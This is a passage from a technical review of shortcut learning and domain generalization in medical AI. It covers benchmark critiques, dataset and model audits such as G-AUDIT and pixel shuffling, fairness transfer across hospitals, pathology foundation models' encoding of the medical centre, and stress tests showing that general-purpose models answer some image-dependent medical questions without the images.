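Pretraining complicates the comparison further. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) objects that DomainBed lets every method start from pretrained weights, which may already contain information about the supposedly unseen environment. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) raise the same concern about models trained on large web datasets in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. Pretraining does not directly favour ERM, since all the methods in DomainBed start from the same weights, but it may leave less for an invariance method to improve. Broad pretraining is still useful to a hospital that only wants a good model, whatever the source of the benefit.

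### Causal features

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, tested whether a model restricted to the causes of an outcome transfers better, as it should if causes predict more reliably than effects. They used 16 prediction tasks with tabular data, some of them about health. For each task, they selected the features that influence the outcome and compared models using only those features with models using all of them. In every task, the models using all the features were more accurate in both the training environment and the new one.

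This is compatible with the theory, because a somewhat unstable feature can still improve predictions considerably. In the example of an exposure, a disease and a laboratory value, the exposure alone gives a squared error of 10, and both variables together give 0.91. The variance of the laboratory assay's noise would have to rise from 1 to more than 12 at the new hospital before the exposure alone predicted better.

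Nastl and Hardt also found that the causal models lost at least as much accuracy as the full models when moved to a new environment. This is harder to reconcile with the theory, which predicts that causal models will lose less. Methods designed to find causal or invariant relations did no better than ordinary training on the selected features. Algorithms for discovering causes either failed to run or chose features that predicted no better than the researchers' own selection. The findings did not change when the researchers allowed for mistakes in classifying the features.

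*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replies that several of the causal features had an unstable relation to the outcome, while some of the non-causal features had a stable one. On this account, the experiment shows that the conditions for causal prediction did not hold.

The reply justifies searching for stable features but undermines the advice to use causal ones. Separating stable features from causal ones makes sense for diagnosis, which relies on effects of disease such as the opacity. But if medical knowledge about causes does not identify the stable features, developers have to find them by comparing environments, and most clinical datasets include only a few environments.

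### Whether the benchmarks test invariance

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that most benchmarks could not reveal an invariant model's advantage even if it existed. On these benchmarks, models that are more accurate on data like the training data are usually also more accurate in the new environment, a pattern called accuracy on the line. If spurious features did serious harm in the new environment, the models that exploited them best in training should do worse there.

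The three-hospital example shows how a benchmark can miss the problem. In training, a model that relies on the mark scores 85%, and one that relies on the opacity scores 75%. Suppose the mark agrees with the diagnosis for 78% of patients at the test hospital. The correlation is weaker there, but the model that relies on the mark still scores higher, 78% to 75%, so ordinary training ranks first on the benchmark. The model that relies on the opacity scores higher only if the mark agrees with the diagnosis for fewer than 75% of patients.

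*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* derives general conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on spurious features and finds that most leading datasets show accuracy on the line. If this is right, ERM's performance on them is weak evidence that spurious features are harmless.

One answer is that the benchmarks may be representative. If the mark's agreement usually stays above 75% at new hospitals, the model that follows the mark is the better choice at most of them. Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network is a partial example, since training on pooled data inflated its internal score but still gave the best result in Indiana. In that case, the benchmarks measure how well the model would do at a typical hospital, but they leave out rare hospitals like C, where it would be wrong for 90% of patients.

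An average can also hide failures at a hospital where the shortcut works. At hospital B, the model that follows the mark is right for 90% of patients and wrong for all of the remaining 10%. The opacity model is right for 75% of that remaining group. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard test sets for such groups in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. Their method, OODSelect, looks for examples on which models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse. In some datasets, it found a group of these examples that made up more than half of the test set. Such a search could find some examples by chance, but the groups are more convincing because their images share recognizable content. A hospital could check whether its own patients resemble them.

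Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend building better benchmarks around external events that changed a correlation, such as a pandemic. The 2012 change in angiogram referrals is one such event, because doctors altered which patients entered the data. A benchmark could train models on data from several hospitals before such a change and test them on data from afterwards, but it would need far more than 92 patients to distinguish between methods.

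## Audits of datasets and trained models

Developers often have no data from a second hospital. They can still audit a dataset before training by measuring which recorded attributes a model could use as shortcuts. After training, they can audit the model by measuring what its representation contains and whether its errors differ between groups of patients.

### Utility and detectability

A network can use an attribute as a shortcut only if the attribute is associated with the outcome in the training data and the network can recognize it in the input. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues call these two properties utility and detectability in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025; final version in *npj Digital Medicine*, 2026). Their method, G-AUDIT, measures both for every attribute recorded with a dataset.

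Utility is the mutual information between the attribute A and the label Y:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, so utility is how much knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the label. The researchers also correct for agreement by chance and rescale the result so that 1 means the attribute determines the label. In the three-hospital example, half the patients at A and B are ill, so H(Y) is 1 bit. Knowing whether an image has a mark leaves 0.61 bits of uncertainty, so the mark's utility is 0.39. The opacity's utility is 0.19. The hospital's utility is 0 even if a network could recognize the hospital perfectly, because pneumonia is equally common at A and B.

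Utility can be calculated from the labels and recorded attributes alone. Detectability requires training a network:

1. Divide the dataset into K parts.
2. Train a network on all parts but one to predict the attribute from the input, such as the year from a photograph.
3. Predict the attribute for the remaining part, and repeat until every patient has a prediction Â.
4. Calculate MI(A; Â).

The disease itself can distort step 2. If melanoma is more common in older patients, a network can guess a patient's age partly by recognizing melanoma, even if nothing else in the photograph reveals age. Drenkow and colleagues therefore train separate networks on the malignant and benign images when the disease causes the input.

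When the input causes the outcome, G-AUDIT trains one network on all patients, because separating them by outcome would create a false association. Suppose that trauma and a serious disease are unrelated but both can kill. Among patients who died, those without wounds are more likely to have had the disease. A network trained only on patients who died could use signs of the disease to predict the absence of wounds.

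Attributes with both high utility and high detectability are the most suspect, but a high ranking doesn't prove that they are spurious. If the records listed lung opacities, those would also score high on both measures, and a pneumonia model should use them, so someone with medical knowledge has to review the list.

An optional last step uses an attribute's utility to estimate how much performance a model could lose. The researchers add an artificial attribute that is always visible, such as a watermark, and vary how often it agrees with the label in training. They then test the model on data in which the artificial attribute always contradicts the label. The resulting fall in AUROC approximates the worst case for a real attribute with the same utility.

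### Audits of photographs, notes and intensive-care records

Drenkow and colleagues first audited ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, which they labelled as malignant or benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Original image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Original image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
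| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image size have no medical meaning but can reveal the camera or the clinic. The networks could recognize the original size even after all photographs were resized to the same dimensions. Skin colour was easier to detect than age, but it carried no information about malignancy in this dataset, so using it would not improve a model's predictions.

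A utility of 0.05 is small, about that of a yes-or-no cue that agrees with an evenly split label 63% of the time. In the worst case, AUROC still fell by about 0.2. The test is deliberately severe, because a real attribute would rarely be perfectly visible in every image and wrong for every patient at a new hospital.

The second audit covered 5,201 passages from doctors' notes, which experts had annotated for stigmatizing language about patients. The three tasks concerned a patient's credibility, compliance, and appearance or demeanour. For the last two, the clinical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex. Earlier work on the same notes found that models for these tasks probably encoded race and sex only as far as the specialty revealed them. A model that relies on specialty can still treat groups differently, since all the obstetric patients were female and about 95%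 of the paediatric patients were Black.

The third audit used 34,386 records from MIMIC-III to predict death among intensive-care patients. Many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an unrecorded temperature. Whether a patient received a ventilator or drugs that raise blood pressure was also highly detectable. This is unsurprising, since a table of records often contains such attributes directly. The audit is more useful here for ranking attributes by utility, but doctors must still decide whether ventilator use is a legitimate sign of severe illness or a result of local practice.

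G-AUDIT can detect a shortcut such as chest drains only if someone has recorded which patients had a drain. Drenkow and colleagues suggest that it would have found such known shortcuts automatically, but in the pneumothorax study a radiologist first had to notice the drains and then label them by hand. G-AUDIT also examines attributes one at a time, so it could miss two attributes that predict the outcome only in combination.

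### Estimating external performance by shuffling

Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, proposed a method that requires no recorded attributes. They assume that the reliable signs of disease lie in the arrangement of the data, such as the shape of the heart on an X-ray, and that the overall mix of bright and dark pixels mostly reflects the equipment. The method has three steps:

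1. Train a network in the ordinary way and measure its AUROC on held-out patients, P_source.
2. Shuffle the pixels within each image at random, train a second network on the shuffled images, and measure its AUROC on shuffled held-out images, P_shuffled.
3. Estimate the AUROC at another hospital as P_source − P_shuffled + 0.5.

If the shuffled images contain no useful information, P_shuffled is 0.5 and the estimate equals the original score. For heart recordings, the researchers shuffled the order of the measurements, and for text, they shuffled the words and the letters within each word.

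The estimate was tested on 13 datasets with 207,487 patients. The table gives AUROCs from one external test for each kind of data, except X-rays, which have two.

| Training data | Source | Shuffled | Estimate | External |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, Boston (MIMIC-CXR), tested at Stanford | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| CT scans, interstitial lung disease | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
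| Electrocardiograms | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Lung sounds | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Discharge summaries, readmission | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

On average, the source score was 0.20 higher than the external score, while the estimate was only 0.04 lower. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in that second average, and the estimate's average absolute error was about 0.05. The estimate was still far more accurate than the source score, but the external scores did not vary much. Guessing their average of 0.68 for every dataset would have given an average error of about 0.06, although nobody could have known that average in advance.

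The shuffled networks scored only 0.52 on average on shuffled data from other hospitals, so nearly everything they had learned was specific to the original data. The electrocardiograms were an exception, with a score of 0.60, perhaps because thickened heart muscle can produce larger voltages, which shuffling does not remove. This would explain part of the large error in that row.

Subtracting the shuffled score also assumes that the ordinary network relies fully on the shortcut and that the shortcut becomes useless elsewhere. In the three-hospital example, if shuffling preserves the scanner mark but destroys the opacity, the estimate would be 0.914 − 0.85 + 0.5, or 0.56. This is reasonable for a hospital where the mark is unrelated to pneumonia, since the pooled model's AUROC there would be 0.63. At hospital C, where the relation is reversed, the model's AUROC would be 0.145, so the method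 gives no lower limit on performance.

Ong Ly and colleagues acknowledge that shuffling misses shortcuts that depend on arrangement, and that it can make real signs of disease look like shortcuts if those signs change the overall brightness. They suggest other alterations for particular tasks, such as masking the lungs before training a pneumonia model.

The same study tested whether pooling data from hospitals helps. A network trained on X-rays from both MIMIC-CXR and NIH scored 0.69 at Stanford, compared with 0.73 for one trained on MIMIC-CXR alone. The shuffled score rose from 0.63 to 0.68, so the pooled data contained more information unrelated to anatomy. The researchers suggest that the network detected each image's source and used that source's shortcuts. Adding Stanford's images to MIMIC-CXR barely changed performance at NIH, at 0.77 compared with 0.76.

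### Recognizing race from images

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Judy Gichoya and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On data from outside the training set, the AUROC was 0.91–0.99 for X-rays, 0.87–0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms. Doctors cannot normally tell a patient's race from such images.

Body mass index predicted race with an AUROC of only 0.55, and the patients' diseases and breast density each reached 0.61, so none of these could explain how well the networks recognized race. The networks could still recognize it after the researchers filtered out much of the images' detail, and no single part of the body accounted for this. A developer therefore cannot remove the information by cropping or blurring a known region.

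Gichoya and colleagues trained their networks specifically to recognize race, so their results do not establish that diagnostic models use it. *Drop the shortcuts* describes the ability to recognize race as a potential source of differences in performance between groups, and reports that randomly changing the training images makes race harder to detect and improves fairness.

### Why a readable attribute may not be used

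To find out whether a diagnostic network has encoded an attribute, auditors usually keep its representation fixed and train a new last layer, called a probe, to predict that attribute. If the probe succeeds, the representation contains information about the attribute, but the diagnosis may not depend on it.

Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, z₁ for the opacity and z₂ for the scanner mark, and the network's own last layer computes its score as

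s = 2z₁ + 0z₂

A probe can recover the mark perfectly from z₂, but adding or removing the mark would not change the score, because the diagnostic layer gives it no weight. Similarly, the photoacoustic network trained with balanced machines still encoded which machine was used, but the machine made no noticeable difference to its output.

An attribute may also be predictable from a representation because it is related to the disease. If a condition is more common in older patients, even a representation that contains only the correct diagnosis reveals something about age. Drenkow and colleagues add that some information about an attribute may be useful for the task even when the dataset is balanced for that attribute.

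Ben Glocker and colleagues made the same argument about race in 2023, in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. They concluded that retraining the last layer is not enough to establish whether a model uses a patient's characteristics. Some of the differences in error rates between groups disappeared when the researchers resampled the test data to make the groups more alike in age and disease.

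A failed probe is not conclusive either, because a more powerful one might succeed. *ShortKit-ML*, a toolkit for auditing representations, therefore combines several kinds of test. In simulations without any shortcut, three of its 12 methods raised false alarms, but requiring at least seven to agree eliminated them. This rule is also less sensitive, and would miss the weakest planted shortcut, which only five methods detected. Agreement between methods is stronger evidence that the information is present, but does not prove that a diagnostic model uses it.

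Changing an attribute in the input and checking whether the prediction changes is a better test of whether a model uses that attribute. Researchers can do this with surgical ink and the letters on X-rays, but not with race, because nobody knows which properties of the image to change. Comparing error rates between groups is easier, but the rates can also differ because one group has milder disease or less accurate labels.

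### Fairness at the original hospital and elsewhere

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, combined probes with error rates. They trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, covering four tasks, four demographic attributes and six training methods, with 12 settings, each repeated three times. The tasks were to detect an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a pneumothorax or the absence of any finding. The attributes were age, race, sex, and race and sex together.

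The researchers measured fairness by comparing how often the model missed disease in two groups. For the three diseases, they compared the share of patients with the disease whom the model classified as not having it. For "no finding", they compared the share of patients with a finding whom the model classified as healthy. With ordinary training, the gap between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100 was as large as 30 percentage points.

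Models that encoded an attribute more strongly also tended to have larger fairness gaps. For "no finding", the correlation was 0.82 for age and 0.81 for race and sex together. For pneumothorax, it was 0.59 for sex. These correlations are consistent with models using demographic information as a shortcut. But Yang and colleagues did not change the demographic information within a given model, so the training settings could have affected both its encoding and its fairness. They also warn that a model may encode an attribute without using it.

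They then tried to correct the shortcuts with rebalancing, GroupDRO, averaging the network's weights over the course of training, and two versions of adversarial training, one across all patients and one among those with the same outcome.

The corrections worked at the original hospital. Ordinary models for detecting an enlarged heart had a gap of about 20 points between the youngest and oldest groups. GroupDRO and adversarial training could close this gap while keeping a similar AUROC. Results were similar for other attributes, and for photographs of skin and the retina.

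However, fairer models did worse on some other measures. In the "no finding" task, models with smaller gaps in error rates between groups had larger gaps in the accuracy of their predicted probabilities (correlation −0.85 for age). A model generally cannot equalize both when a disease is more common in one group. The fairer models also had lower average precision and F1 scores.

To test whether fairness transferred, Yang and colleagues applied the models to X-rays from Stanford, NIH, Spain, Vietnam and another American collection. A model's AUROC at the original Boston hospital predicted its AUROC elsewhere well, but its fairness there did not reliably predict its fairness elsewhere. Across 16 combinations of task and attribute, the correlation between fairness at the original hospital and fairness elsewhere was negative for five and weakly positive for three. It was 0.98 for fluid around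 the lungs with age as the attribute, but −0.50 for pneumothorax with race and sex combined, meaning that models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere.

Moving a model to a new site can affect groups differently. A model trained at Stanford to recognize X-rays without a finding was almost equally accurate for women and men there, so there was little gap to close by removing a shortcut. In Boston, the share of patients with a finding whom the model called healthy rose by 3.9 percentage points for women but only 0.8 for men, which created a gap of 3.2 points.

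Yang and colleagues compared eight ways for developers with data from only one hospital to choose a model. They tested these on 42 combinations of external dataset, task and attribute, considering only models with good overall performance. Choosing models whose representations contained the least information about the attribute led to smaller fairness gaps at other sites, on average, than choosing those with the smallest gap at the original hospital. Among the training methods, adversarial training across all patients gave the fairest results at new sites.

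This is some of the best evidence that removing information from a representation can help outside the original hospital, but it concerns averages, and no model was fairest everywhere. The reported p-value for comparing the two selection rules, about 10⁻⁹⁴, appears to come from comparing bootstrap resamples, so it depends partly on how many resamples the researchers drew. The results on race also come from a single external dataset, since only the Boston and Stanford collections recorded race. Yang and colleagues also agree with the objection about causal covariates, that a model should not ignore an attribute that affects the disease.

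### Foundation models and the medical centre

Large pretrained models might reduce the problem because they learn from many hospitals before anyone trains them for a diagnosis. In pathology they still encode the medical centre, and *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* introduced a simple measure of how strongly. For each image, the researchers found the 50 images with the most similar representations and calculated

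R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre)

adding up the counts over all images. A value below 1 means that images resemble others from their own centre more often than others of their own cancer type. Of the ten models, only Virchow2 exceeded 1, with 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, lower than the 0.84 of its predecessor, Phikon, so a newer version is not always more robust.

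The researchers also examined errors by a classifier that gives each image the most common cancer type among its nearest neighbours. For breast and colon cancer, 20% of the neighbours responsible for errors would come from the image's own centre if the centre had no influence. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest of these neighbours did. This classifier cannot learn to ignore the centre because it uses the representation without reweighting any part of it. A trained last layer could give the centre less weight, so the result probably exaggerates the problem for many diagnostic models.

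The larger test of 20 models mentioned earlier comes from *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* by Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), published in *Nature Communications* in June 2026. Their benchmark, PathoROB, uses a revised index with a maximum of 1. The models scored between 0.463 and 0.877, according to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*. HealthCapital's *A benchmark for trustworthy clinical AI* reports that Virchow2's representation mainly separated tumour from normal tissue, with a secondary division by centre.

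The consequences can be serious when the centre is also associated with the diagnosis. analytica-world's *Hospital "Fingerprint" Helps AI Identify Misdiagnoses in Cancer Tissue* describes a clearly malignant sample that a model classified as healthy because it came from a hospital that had supplied almost only healthy samples. Pretraining did not prevent the model from using this shortcut, which Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network could also use.

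Further training can reduce the influence of the centre. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, 2026) retrained ten models to be less sensitive to scanners and stains. The table gives results for five of them before and after retraining. Camelyon is the part of PathoROB with the lymph node slides from five Dutch centres, and Patho-Bench is a separate collection of diagnostic and prognostic tasks, scored out of 100.

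| Model | PathoROB average | Camelyon only | Patho-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 → 0.92 | 0.48 → 0.91 | 54.6 → 58.0 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 → 0.91 | 0.54 → 0.90 | 55.6 → 57.3 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 → 0.92 | 0.80 → 0.94 | 55.4 → 56.8 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 → 0.81 | 0.02 → 0.70 | 54.1 → 55.8 |
| Phikon | 0.48 → 0.63 | 0.01 → 0.24 | 53.3 → 55.0 |

Robustness improved for all ten models, and the average index rose from 0.72 to 0.87. Phikon-v2's representations of the Camelyon images grouped by centre and not by presence of tumour before retraining, and the reverse afterwards. None of the five centres had contributed images to the retraining, so the effect carried over to new centres.

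The retrained models performed slightly better on ordinary tasks, gaining an average of 1.7 points on Patho-Bench. This is encouraging because strong invariance penalties often reduce accuracy when there is no shift. Filiot and colleagues work at Waiv, the company that releases the models. They measured robustness by how the representations are arranged, and did not test whether diagnostic models built on those representations make fewer errors when centre and diagnosis are correlated in training.

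A model's robustness ranking depends on the test. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology* simulated different staining conditions for classifiers that detect microsatellite instability, a genetic feature of some tumours that guides treatment. The foundation models UNI2-h and H-Optimus-1 were more robust than Virchow2, contrary to earlier reports. One classifier was among the three best for both accuracy and robustness even though it used a less robust foundation model. Training the later layers had apparently compensated for the weaker representation, which is consistent with the idea that a classifier can encode a feature without using it.

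Results for sarcomas, a rare and varied group of tumours, were also more favourable. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* compared seven models on slides deliberately stained and scanned in different ways. The foundation models UNI-v2, Virchow and TITAN were fairly robust, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied stains, which a laboratory could plausibly supply itself.

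Pretraining has not removed demographic information either. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* examined a model trained on chest X-rays and text. The model missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients, and these gaps were larger than those of board-certified radiologists. Its representation also predicted patients' race much more accurately than radiologists could.

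### Stress tests of general-purpose models

General-purpose models answer medical questions in words, often about an accompanying image. The question itself can contain a shortcut, for example if its wording makes one diagnosis much more likely than the other options. *Evaluating the robustness and readiness of large frontier models in health AI applications*, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, tests for such shortcuts.

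*The Illusion of Readiness*, a 2025 preprint by Yu Gu, Hoifung Poon and colleagues, stress-tests OpenAI's GPT-5, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and DeepSeek-VL2 on six medical benchmarks. The researchers removed the images, reordered the answer options, replaced some of the wrong options, and swapped images for ones that made a different option correct.

Removing the images lowered GPT-5's accuracy on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* only from about 81% to about 68%. That alone is weak evidence of a shortcut, because a patient's history can be enough for a diagnosis. The researchers then selected 175 questions that should be impossible to answer without the image. GPT-5 still answered about 38% of them correctly without it, compared with 20% for guessing. When the researchers replaced the images with ones that made another option correct, accuracy fell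 sharply, which suggests that the models had partly relied on familiar pairings of question and answer.

Unlike a probe, these tests measure what a model uses, because they change the input and record the answer. Their results apply only to the models tested, and newer models have since appeared. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reports on a different *Nature Medicine* study, in which GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed two specialized clinical tools on several medical benchmarks. A model can also raise its score by exploiting such cues better, so higher benchmark scores do not show whether the newer models rely on them less.
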